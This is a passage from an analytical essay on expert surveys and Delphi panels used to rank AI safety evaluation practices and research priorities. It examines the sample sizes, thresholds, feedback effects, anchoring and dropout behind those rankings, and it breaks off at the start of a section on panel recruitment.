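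Incentives explain the split on readiness checks more convincingly than the split on piloting, because a company can run a pilot in private without revealing anything to competitors or regulators. The organisers could test their explanation by asking a new panel about two versions of the same readiness check, one kept inside the company and one that outsiders can verify. If company staff supported only the private version, disclosure would be the obstacle. If they rejected both, cost or doubts about the check's usefulness would be more likely reasons.

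Preregistration may be the easiest of the three to make acceptable. Carro et al. (2026) propose PrepEval, a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. The AI Evaluation Digest describes it as a checklist for organisations that don't know how to begin, and completing it also produces the documentation they would need later. Evaluators preregister before most of the evaluation, so they can run a pilot first. The protocol partly answers the objection about extra work, but it wouldn't satisfy a company that wants to keep its plans secret.

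### Why the minimum list is not a ranking

The panel decided which practices to include in the guidance but did not rank them by importance. A practice that every panellist supported has the same standing on the list as one that only just met both thresholds.

Sorting the 27 practices by support would not rank them by importance either. Stating the exact version of the tested model would probably get more votes than checking whether a test predicts behaviour in the real world, because it takes a minute and hardly anyone has a reason to object. Checking a test's predictions could take months, but progress on that problem might matter more. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test.

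The group thresholds make this problem worse for anyone who wants priorities. They remove any practice that one group mostly rejects, and a group may reject a practice because the group would have to change its behaviour. Externally verifiable readiness checks could be worth more than several of the practices that passed, but the panel's result neither supports nor refutes that.

To rank the practices, the organisers would have to ask a different question, such as which five an evaluator with limited time should adopt first. Reuel and colleagues came closer to this in their interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. They looked at which information these people needed to do their work, which was merely useful, and how the answers varied between types of reader. A regulator and an engineer might therefore need different rankings. AISI's *International consensus and open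 questions in AI evaluations* lists principles that an international network of government institutes agrees on, but leaves open which measures evaluators should prioritise.

### Uptake since June 2026

Individuals and organisations from around the world signed a public statement that accompanied the guidance. The June Digest treats the signatures as evidence of support across sectors. They show public endorsement, but signing takes much less effort than changing how an organisation tests its models. No detailed critique of the panel seems to have appeared.

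The audit by Reuel and colleagues of more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models suggests how much would have to change. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time.

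These figures measure what evaluators published, and some may have kept better records in private. The audit's fields also don't match the 27 practices exactly. But repeating the audit in a year or two would test the guidance better than counting signatures would.

In September 2026, NPR reported that outside evaluators still had no uniform set of rules to follow. That month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. This general promise is a much weaker commitment than letting an outside evaluator verify that a particular test is ready before it begins.

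Although the guidance published in June covers maintenance, *Between Rigor and Reality* reported in November that the field still had no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. It calls on companies to publish at least high-level descriptions of how they evaluate safety, and on companies and academics to develop shared standards for updating and retiring benchmarks.

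## How do surveys without feedback rounds rank safety practices and research?

The Evals Consensus panel produced an unranked list of practices. Other researchers have produced rankings, or something close to them, by surveying experts once, without the feedback rounds of a Delphi panel. Their results depend heavily on the questions they asked.

### A ranking of research topics

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published a survey meant to help funders decide which technical research on AI reliability and security to pay for. Funders already had good overviews of the field, but none ranked the topics. For example, conference participants revised the shared text of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) through several rounds of comments, but they did not score its contents.

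O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 topics in 20 categories, starting from a published review of problems in language-model safety and revising the list with about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers, including those who were first authors on papers cited as examples of each topic, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the topics in them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. The importance statement was that solving a topic's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The "promise" score, the product of the two means, can be at most 25. These were the top ten:

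| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
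| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Tests for groups of AI agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Security of groups of AI agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.06 | 4 |
| Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 |

Most of these topics involve testing or monitoring AI systems. Theoretical work on why neural networks learn came last.

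The survey collected 546 assessments, or about ten per respondent but only 5.2 per topic. Six of the top ten topics had four or fewer raters. Respondents could also answer one question about a topic and skip the other, so the two questions could have different raters.

Small groups of raters produce extreme averages more easily than large ones. Nine topics had only three ratings on at least one of the two questions, and these included the top two topics and the bottom four. Topics with ten or more ratings on both questions scored between 8.04 and 18.59. The sixth-ranked topic, detecting hidden abilities, has better support than the five above it because 16 people rated it and they agreed more closely than raters did on almost any other topic.

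The list of the 15 "most promising" topics also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues said that a topic needed a mean of at least 4 on both questions, but the topics in 11th and 12th place had tractability ratings of 3.86 and 3.50. Exactly 15 topics do meet the rule, but the list omits two of them, communication between AI agents (16th place) and aligning AI with many different sets of values (19th).

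### Topics that nobody rated, or that the wrong people may have rated

O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 of the 105 topics because two or fewer people had rated them on at least one question. These included all 24 topics in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. Privacy research is missing from the ranking because hardly any respondents rated it, but a funder who looks only at the ranking might conclude that experts think little of it. Methods for auditing AI systems are missing for the same reason, so the ranking doesn't cover research on auditing, a practice that experts in other surveys strongly favour.

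The people who rated the topics that stayed in may have been biased. The organisers invited people who had published on particular topics and encouraged them to rate the areas they knew, so researchers who believe in their own work could have raised its score. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues cannot check whether this happened. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one topic both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal. But most people who have chosen to work on a problem probably think that it matters and that money would help.

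### Important topics that $10 million may not solve

O'Brien and colleagues also picked out topics with high importance and much lower tractability. Their summary counts eight, but the results list nine:

| Topic | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain of hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
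| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves or leaking their own data | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting tampered models or training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 |

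Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Confidential computing protects weights and data during use by keeping them inside a sealed part of the hardware. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting at information a model has learned even when its ordinary answers don't reveal it.

The extra topic is probably iterated distillation and amplification, a method of using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones. It has the smallest gap between the two ratings, and it doesn't fit the summary's description of the eight topics as either security engineering or attempts to understand models more deeply.

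The summary overstates the result by calling the eight topics "not tractable" at this scale. A rating of 3 is neutral, and only two of the nine topics were rated below it. Understanding how language models reason is listed both among the 15 most promising topics and among those that are too hard.

The low ratings also apply only to spending $10 million over two years. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger and longer programmes for the security topics, possibly with government money. That is a sensible reading of the ratings, but the survey had no question about whether $100 million over five years would be enough. An expert who doubted that $10 million would help may have thought the sum too small, or the problem too hard to solve with any amount of money.

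### Fifty practices that almost everyone liked

O'Brien and colleagues modelled their survey on an earlier one by Schuett and colleagues (2023), reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. The earlier survey was about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from these companies, from universities and from civil society, and 51 responded in April and May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what the companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Half of them finished within 11 minutes.

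For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. According to the paper's abstract, 98% agreed with each of five practices:

- assessing risks before a model's release
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- third-party model audits
- safety restrictions on how people use models
- red-teaming

The detailed results add two more practices at 98%, monitoring deployed systems and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it.

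A regulator can use these results to see whether a practice has support, but they hardly rank the leading practices. Seven practices tie for first place at 98% agreement, which means that all but one of the 51 respondents agreed. Changing one person's answer would move a practice out of the tie. The mean ratings separate the seven only slightly. Risk assessment scored about 1.9 and third-party audits about 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. A gap of 0.1 would result if five of the 51 people chose "somewhat agree" instead of "strongly agree".

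One reason the ratings barely separate the practices is that respondents could strongly agree with all 50 without saying which should come first, even though a company has limited staff and time before a release. Respondents from the AGI companies were the most favourable, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for universities. They may know best what is workable, but their anonymous answers didn't commit their employers to anything.

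The abstract wording of the statements also made agreement easy. Schuett and colleagues did not specify when or how companies should carry out each practice, so someone who wanted audits immediately and someone who wanted them only when AGI was close could both strongly agree. The researchers think this raised agreement, and they consider the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug" because others can work out the details of practices that already have support. That is a fair defence of a list of principles, but it doesn't help anyone decide which practice to fund or require first.

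The lowest-rated practice was notifying other AGI companies before releasing a powerful model, with a mean of 0.4. About 42% of respondents were in favour, 28.9% were neutral, 15.8% didn't know and only 13.2% disagreed. It came last mainly because people were unsure or indifferent. Further research might change their minds, but it would probably do less to persuade firm opponents.

### Choosing ten measures out of 27

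Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) combined agreement ratings with a forced choice. They invited 303 experts to assess 27 measures for reducing the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, meaning large-scale harms to society, and 76 took part. They first asked about each measure's effect in four risk areas: critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They then asked respondents to choose which ten of the 27 measures they would combine.

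Three measures did well on both questions: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of experts agreed with each in all four areas, and more than 40% included each in the ten measures they chose. Uuk and colleagues named eight priority measures in all.

A forced choice separates items better than agreement ratings because respondents have to show what they would give up. An expert who agrees with all 27 measures doesn't affect a ranking based on agreement, since each measure gains the same support. If the same expert has to choose ten, the other 17 get no vote from that expert. Suppose 95 of 100 experts agree with each of three measures. The ratings are tied, but if each expert could keep only one measure, the votes might split 70, 20 and 10. A regulator with time for only one new rule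 would then know which measure most experts would keep.

The results of a forced choice should be compared with what chance would produce, though. If everyone chose ten of the 27 measures at random, each would appear in about 37% of the selections. With 76 respondents, chance could easily move a measure several points above or below that. Passing 40% is therefore weak evidence by itself that a measure is a priority. A share of 60% or 70% would be much stronger evidence.

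Forced choices can also hide support. A measure that every expert considers the eleventh best gets no votes at all, while one that half the experts rank first and the other half last gets 50%. Similar measures may also take votes from each other. An expert who has already chosen third-party audits may leave out access for independent researchers, even if they consider it useful, because the two overlap. Asking for a combination of measures makes this more likely, since a good combination avoids duplication.

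Looking for measures that succeed in all four risk areas favours broad measures. A measure that greatly reduces the danger of biological weapons but does nothing about discrimination would fail this test, although it might save more lives than one that helps a little in every area. The two questions work best together, because the ratings show which measures experts would accept for each risk, and the choices show which they would keep if they couldn't have them all.

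### Security projects and what they cost

A newer ranking covers AI security, which includes protecting AI systems from theft and attack. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe a workshop where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated 68 possible projects for importance. The participants gave their ratings separately and then discussed them in small groups, but the paper reports no second rating, so this was not a Delphi either. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts. They combined the three figures:

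cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which gets an equal share of the credit with those already under way.

A national strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems scored highest for importance, at 46.89. A public collection of security guidance and training materials is cheap and ranked first for cost-effectiveness, though it scored only 8.75 for importance. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies came eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues say that two projects made the top ten on both measures, these protocols and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, but the framework was 11th for importance according to their own scores.

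Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance but had a cost-effectiveness score of 0.02, compared with 2.29 for the collection of guidance. It was rated about five times as important, but the formula divided importance by a number reflecting effort and existing work, and that number was several hundred times larger for confidential computing. An important project can therefore score low because it is difficult, because others are already working on it, or both.

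The importance scores are also sensitive to changes in a single rating. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given participants, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 participants rated a project and one changed a 4 to a 5, its average would rise by 6.4 points, enough to lift the fifth-placed project to first.

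Some of the people behind the ranking also had a financial interest in it. Gekker works for Irregular, a company that helped design the study and sells security testing and audits. Audit protocols and standards for red-teaming had the second and third highest cost-effectiveness scores. The paper discloses this conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of influence. The workshop participants, not Irregular, supplied the importance ratings, but the conflict is still a reason for some caution about these two results.

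In the RAND Delphi on legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes, Romanosky and colleagues asked about desirability and feasibility separately. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, the panel considered nearly all 11 approaches desirable, so that question alone would have distinguished between them almost as poorly as the 2023 survey distinguished between company practices. The approaches differed more in feasibility. The panellists doubted that mandatory measures could succeed in the current US political climate, and found voluntary safety standards and incentives to discover and disclose risks the most promising.

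### What companies and lawmakers have done since

Some of the favoured practices are now legal duties in the EU. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

Nearly every expert in the 2023 survey, including those from AI companies, agreed that companies should assess risks before release. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on risk assessment. The highest grade was C+, and four companies received an F. The grades combine six indicators, so a poor grade may mean that a company doesn't assess risks, assesses them badly, or assesses them in secret.

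*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a shift in companies' written policies from principles and voluntary commitments to specific requirements for research, model evaluation and release decisions. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, however, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from earlier safety commitments. Both can be right, because a company can write more detailed rules while promising less.

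There is much more agreement on third-party audits than action to carry them out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework half marks for letting outsiders replicate its evaluations. The company said it would publish key materials and seek advice from external experts, but did not commit to having anyone reproduce or audit its results. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues from more than 20 organisations were still setting out what a rigorous audit of a leading AI company should involve.

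### What a second round would have added

A second round would have helped O'Brien and colleagues most where well-informed people disagreed. Twelve people rated the importance and tractability of building AI systems that developers can verify are safe. Ratings varied more for this topic than for any other, so its 45th place combines enthusiastic and deeply sceptical ratings. Respondents could write comments but never saw each other's. Controlled feedback could have shown whether they disagreed about the chances of success or had different kinds of system in mind.

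Another round would also have let respondents rate items the organisers had missed. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents suggested 16 more research topics, and Schuett and colleagues' respondents suggested 50 more practices, as many as the original list contained. Neither survey had respondents rate these suggestions.

The main drawback of adding feedback rounds would have been losing respondents. Saeri and colleagues kept 79% of their panellists through all three rounds. If O'Brien and colleagues had kept the same share, about 42 of their 53 respondents would have remained, and the average number of ratings per topic would have fallen from 5.2 to about 4.1. A topic with only three raters would have had roughly an even chance of losing at least one, and a topic left with two would have dropped out of the ranking. The top two topics were both at risk. Recruiting more raters for those topics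 would have improved the ranking more than asking the same few people again.

Repeating the same question would have achieved very little for Schuett and colleagues, because learning that 98% of experts support audits gives respondents no reason to rank audits above red-teaming. In a second questionnaire, they could instead have split each popular practice into two or three concrete versions and asked respondents to choose a limited number. One version of an audit might give auditors access to the model itself before every major release, and another might only let them read the company's own test results.

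## Does feedback improve judgements or only pull them together?

When panellists see their group's results and answer again, their answers nearly always move closer together. In RAND's early experiments, described in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968), the spread of answers usually narrowed with every round. A second round would probably also have narrowed the spread in the one-off surveys of AI safety practices and made their rankings look more settled. But the rankings would have improved only if people had changed their answers for good reasons.

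### Two accounts of convergence

Lorenz and colleagues (2011) list several reasons why people revise an estimate after seeing other people's. They may suspect that the others know more, trust the wisdom of the crowd, give in to peer pressure, or learn something when the group discusses the facts.

These reasons lead to two accounts of what happens in a Delphi panel. In the first, less informed panellists move towards better-informed ones, because people who know the subject keep their answers while those who were guessing notice that they are far from the rest and adjust. In the second, everyone moves towards the majority, whether or not it is right.

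Suppose five panellists estimate a number whose true value is 60, and they answer 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70. Their mean is 40. On the first account, the two lowest were guessing, so they move to 40 and the others keep their answers. The mean rises to 50, which halves the error. On the second account, all five move halfway towards 40 and answer 25, 30, 40, 50 and 55. The spread halves, but the mean is still 40, and the panellist who was right is now 10 too low.

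If feedback improves judgements, the panellists who change their answers should mostly be those with the least accurate ones, and the group should become more accurate. If feedback only pulls judgements together, the panellists who change should be those furthest from the group's answer, including any who are right, and accuracy should not rise steadily.

### The RAND experiments

In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues tested feedback on questions with known answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to make estimates. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers. Between rounds, the students saw the group's median and quartiles (the limits of the middle half of the answers).

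The median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. So 64% of the medians that changed got better, which is unlikely to be luck. But the gain in accuracy was small, and much smaller than the convergence.

In the five-person example, the median is 40 before and after feedback under both explanations. A median moves only if somebody's estimate crosses it, so simple movement towards the middle can't explain why 140 medians changed. Dalkey concluded that the groups still had some useful information after the first round, and that the second round brought it out in a way he could not explain.

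He also compared the "holdouts", who kept their answers, with the "swingers", who changed them. The holdouts' first answers were more accurate, as the first account predicts. However, those answers also tended to be close to the median. A group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members' answers, so people near it will tend to be more accurate even if they have no idea that they are right. Many holdouts may have kept their answers just because the feedback matched them.

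The size of the changes gives more support to the second account. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it and the larger the change was. Dalkey found that distance from the true answer also had an effect, but a much weaker one than this "pull of the median".

He thought the groups had converged too much. In the first round, groups that agreed more closely were more accurate on average. After feedback, the same amount of agreement came with a larger error. A narrow spread in the final round of a Delphi is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than an equally narrow spread in the first. Feedback also tended to make a group's median worse if its first median was already very close to the truth.

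This compares each group's second answers with its own first answers, so some of the improvement may have come from people thinking about the question again rather than from seeing other people's answers.

### Who changes, and why

Researchers can separate the effect of feedback from the effect of answering a second time by inventing the feedback. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) cites three experiments in which panellists received fictitious first-round results, and their mean answer in the second round moved towards the fictitious figure. OBrien concluded that organisers could use a Delphi to guide opinion as well as collect it. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In a later experiment, people with more than enough mathematical training to estimate the areas of irregular shapes still tended to move towards a false group answer.

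These results show that feedback changes answers even when it is false. The panellists weren't necessarily conformists, because someone who believes that 20 competent colleagues gave a median of 500 has good reason to reconsider an answer of 50, whether or not the organisers are telling the truth. The results are more a warning to organisers, since an accidental error in the feedback would presumably shift answers as a deliberate one does.

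*Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) covers three surveys in which health researchers asked panellists why they had changed their scores. Of the 2,298 reasons given, the most common was having had time to reflect (482). Another 424 involved "vicarious thinking", or considering the question from someone else's position, and panellists attributed 291 of these to having seen other people's scores. In all three surveys, more items met the consensus rule in the second round than in the first. Panellists may not notice or admit that they followed the majority, so the reasons they gave probably understate its influence. Still, these reasons suggest that some of the change would have happened without feedback.

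An experiment on value judgements is more worrying. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, had 21 participants weigh nine goals for transport planning over several quick rounds. The feedback was mostly histograms, because the pace discouraged participants from writing reasons. Those who ended close to the majority were less satisfied with the process and said they had learned less from the feedback. The researchers could not tell cause from effect, but they worried that anonymity had encouraged people to give in "only on paper" and keep their original views.

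This worry is relevant to AI priorities, which also depend on values. It would also help explain why OBrien's review found that convergence tended to fade as time passed between rounds, and that later rounds added little useful information beyond a smaller spread of judgements.

Panellists may stick to their opinions because of their interests rather than their knowledge. In a Delphi on farm and forestry policy, representatives of interest groups held on to their opinions more than other panellists did. AI company staff who refuse to change their view on mandatory audits may know something about audits, or may be reflecting what their employer wants. Either way, if they hold out and everyone else adjusts, the average moves towards their view.

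Whether feedback improves judgements also depends on what the majority believes at the start. Averaging can't remove a bias that the panel shares, as Yaniv (2012) explains. Feedback can't remove it either, and may spread it to the few panellists who didn't have it. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* covers, as its title suggests, questions on which groups like this do badly.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

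By 1974, organisers were using Delphi far more widely than this evidence could justify. Sackman judged conventional Delphi against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, and concluded that it failed both. According to OBrien, he called its consensus "specious" and argued that its users confused collected raw opinions with systematic prediction. He also objected that nobody had shown expert panels to give better results than other people would. He wanted organisers to stop using the method until experiments had established its principles.

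Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconceptions, but he accepted that the method was open to many justified criticisms and needed much more research. In 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* gave a whole issue to responses to the critique. Linstone and Turoff, who edited the 1975 book that includes the transport experiment, described designing and using Delphi as more of an art than a science. They declined to begin with a detailed definition because they thought one would mean that progress had stopped. That attitude is reasonable for people developing a method, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to trust a result.

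Helmer also claimed that experiments showed Delphi to be slightly better than other procedures, and some did. In one that Dalkey describes, Delphi groups forecast 16 economic indices and were more accurate than less structured groups on 13 and less accurate on two. In Dalkey's own comparison, a questionnaire group beat a discussion group on 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be chance. But OBrien reports a study in which Delphi produced the lowest-quality solutions of three methods, and concludes that the evidence for Helmer's claim is inconsistent.

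Sackman was right that agreement in a Delphi can be specious, and the experiments with false feedback are the best evidence for this. His overall verdict was too harsh, because Dalkey's groups improved more often than they got worse. His demand for experimental proof is hard to meet for rankings of AI risks, though. In *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments* (1971), Dalkey and Rourke had two groups of students rate what mattered in higher education and the quality of life, but there were no true answers to compare the ratings with. They could only examine features such as the shape of the distributions. Most had a single peak, so the ratings weren't arbitrary, but that doesn't show that feedback would have improved them.

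### Three kinds of anchor

Anchoring occurs when a person's judgement shifts towards a number they have already seen. A Delphi panellist may see three such numbers: the group's median, their own earlier answer, and any figure in the question.

The three anchors affect agreement differently. The median pulls panellists together, while their own earlier answers, which differ from person to person, keep them apart. A number in the question pulls everyone in the same direction, so it can create agreement in the first round, before any feedback.

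They also deserve different amounts of trust. The median contains other people's knowledge and an earlier answer contains the panellist's own, but a number in the question may contain no information about the answer. The classic laboratory experiments used this kind of anchor and found that even a more or less random number biased people's estimates. But in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier ran four studies with 898 people, and the bias disappeared in the two that departed from the classic design.

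Organisers usually can't tell from a single answer which number a panellist anchored on. Suppose a panellist first puts the chance of some disaster at 5%, learns that the group's median is 20%, rereads a question that mentions 10%, and then answers 11%. The panellist may have moved partway to the median, stayed close to the first answer, or drifted towards the figure in the question. To find out, organisers would have to vary one of the three numbers and keep the other two fixed.

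### Feedback in the 2026 risk panel

All three anchors were present when Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about AI risks. From the second round, panellists saw the anonymous comments, summaries of them and histograms of the group's ratings. The questionnaire also contained their own earlier answers.

A histogram is probably better than a median alone because it shows whether the panel is divided. If half of a panel rates a company's responsibility as 2 and half as 4, the median is 3, which nobody chose, while a histogram shows both groups. Saeri and colleagues chose a Delphi partly because it is meant to reduce conformity and the influence of status. Anonymity can hide panellists' status, but a histogram still lets them see which answer is most popular. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude that some pressure towards consensus remains even in an anonymous panel.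 The comments may have reduced this pressure by giving dissenters' reasons as well as their ratings.

Pre-filled answers create the opposite problem. For each risk in their field, panellists had to give 38 numbers: ten for severity, 21 for vulnerability and seven for responsibility. Someone who rated eight risks had to give about 300. The easiest way to finish the second round was to leave most of the pre-filled answers unchanged. An unchanged answer may therefore mean that the panellist considered the feedback and rejected it, or never looked at it. As a result, the ratings may appear more stable than the panellists' opinions are.

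The scale may have been the most important anchor in the question. Dividing the 100 points evenly among the five levels puts 20% on catastrophe. If the organisers had split the top level into two, an even division would have put 33% there. The panel's average for most risks was below 20%, so the panellists clearly didn't all divide their points evenly. But even a slight pull towards an even split would matter for unlikely events. Someone who believed the chance was 1% and moved a quarter of the way towards 20% would answer almost 6%. This could partly explain why no risk fell below 5% even with pragmatic mitigations, though only a test with a different scale could confirm it.

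The main results give the panel's final answers but not how much those answers changed between rounds. If the public data include every round, other researchers could measure this. They would need to limit the comparison to people who answered both rounds, because dropout can also make a panel appear to converge. They could then check whether people far from the group's average moved more than others and whether the averages changed, but not whether the panel had become more accurate.

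### Summaries written with AI

Saeri and colleagues used large language models to help summarise the panellists' comments, and checked the output themselves. There is a strong practical reason to do this, because if 100 experts each write 50 words about one risk, a panellist has 5,000 words to read about that risk alone. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues investigate how large a panel can become before this kind of feedback overloads or discourages people.

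The more comments there are, the more people will rely on the summary, and the more its wording matters. Beginning with the disagreement, rather than with "most experts stressed the speed of progress", gives readers something to think about instead of a majority to follow. Human editors make the same choices, but their styles might vary across a panel, while one model may give every item the same slant. A model may also turn a specific objection, such as "this attack needs equipment that only a few laboratories have", into "some experts noted practical barriers", which is accurate but omits the fact that might have changed someone's mind.

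Showing the raw comments as well was a good safeguard, because panellists could check the summary against them, but it works only if some of them do. Organisers could measure the effect of the summaries directly by giving half the panel a summary written with AI and the other half one written by people, then comparing the two groups' ratings in the next round. An easier check would be to ask panellists who made unusual comments whether the summary contains their point.

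### When long debates change little

Experience with longer debates suggests that people who have thought about AI risk don't change their minds easily. Beliefs moved little in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even though participants had far more opportunity to argue than a Delphi questionnaire offers. Beliefs also moved little in an adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues described in 2025, in which people who disagreed worked together on their disagreement.

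If a Delphi panel's answers to the same question converged after its members saw a histogram and some comments, it would be fair to doubt that the arguments had persuaded everyone. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an adversarial collaboration brings together people with firm, opposing views, while a panel of 272 probably includes many who have never put a number on the question before and are easier to move. The risk panel's members also still differed widely on the chance of catastrophe in the last round.

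Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for the disagreements that their Delphi left unresolved. It may help explain those disagreements, but the results so far give little reason to expect it to bring the panellists' numbers much closer together.

### Designing better feedback

Dalkey hoped to weaken the pull of the median by hiding it and telling each panellist only where their own answer stood, for example that it was higher than 80% of the others. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran tested this on 20 general knowledge questions in *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970) and found that it worked no better than showing the median and quartiles.

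In the same study, giving people a relevant fact along with the usual statistics produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and people changed more of their answers. This is the clearest evidence for any of the remedies, and it fits the first account of convergence, in which people improve because they learn something. In an AI panel, organisers could add recent figures on losses from AI-assisted fraud before asking about fraud again. They would have to choose the facts carefully, ideally with help from people who disagree, because a one-sided selection would also pull answers towards that side.

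The evidence that feeding back reasons improves judgements is weak. Dalkey asked students with unusual answers to explain them and passed the explanations on, but a control group that received no explanations over the same rounds did just as well. However, the students were guessing about things like telephones in Africa, so their reasons may have been little more than further guesses. An engineer who explains why a monitoring method fails may supply the kind of fact that helped in the 1970 experiment. Organisers should still be careful with very confident comments, since Bolger and Wright warn that confidence can be a sign of status rather than expertise.

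Organisers can also ask for a range instead of a single number. Dalkey had some students give a low, a middle and a high estimate. In the first test, 14 of their medians improved after feedback and five got worse. In a control group, seven improved and one got worse. Dalkey counted the feedback group's result as the greater improvement, but a larger share of the control group's changes were for the better. A second test was more encouraging, with ten medians improving and only one getting worse, but it had no control group. Ranges are still worth collecting because they show how unsure people are.

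Stopping when answers are stable, whether or not they agree, at least removes the incentive to keep pushing participants towards agreement. Scheibe and colleagues test for stability by comparing the histograms from two rounds and counting the net share of participants who have moved. For one transport goal, this was six people out of 21 (29%) after the second round and two (10%) after the third. They treated anything below 15% as stable, because about that share of the people who already agreed with the most common answer moved anyway. By the third round, eight of the nine goals were stable by this measure. But the test doesn't distinguish people whose opinions have settled from people who have given in.

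To find out what feedback does, organisers would have to give different panellists different versions of it. Meijering and Tobi (2016) did this in a working panel, comparing two kinds of feedback in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*. They looked at dropout, changes of opinion, agreement and how useful the experts found the feedback. None of these measures accuracy, which can't be checked when a real panel is working on an unanswered question.

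Rowe and Wright (1996) argue that researchers learn more from studying why individuals change their judgements than from comparing whole methods. A large AI panel could do both. A third of the panellists could answer again with no feedback, a third after seeing only histograms, and a third after seeing histograms and reasons. In a panel like that of Saeri and colleagues, each version would have between 11 and 54 people per risk. That is too few to say much about a single risk, but probably enough to find a general pattern across all 24. If the first group changed their answers as much as the others, time to reflect would be the likely cause.

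Organisers could ask everyone a few of the same questions three months later, without showing them any results. People persuaded by the reasons should mostly keep their final answers, while those who only went along with the majority might return to their first ones.

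## Who joins a panel, who leaves, and what does that do to the result?

A panel can also move towards agreement without anyone changing their mind. Suppose seven of ten panellists support a safety practice in the first round, and two of the three opponents leave before the second. If everyone else gives the same answer again, support rises from 70% to 87.5% (seven of eight). If consensus requires 80% support, the practice fails in the first round and passes in the second. A reader who sees only the two percentages might think the feedback between rounds changed panellists' minds.

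Something similar can happen before the first round, when experts decide whether to take part. That loss is harder to study because the organisers have no ratings from the people who decline.

### Who accepts the invitation

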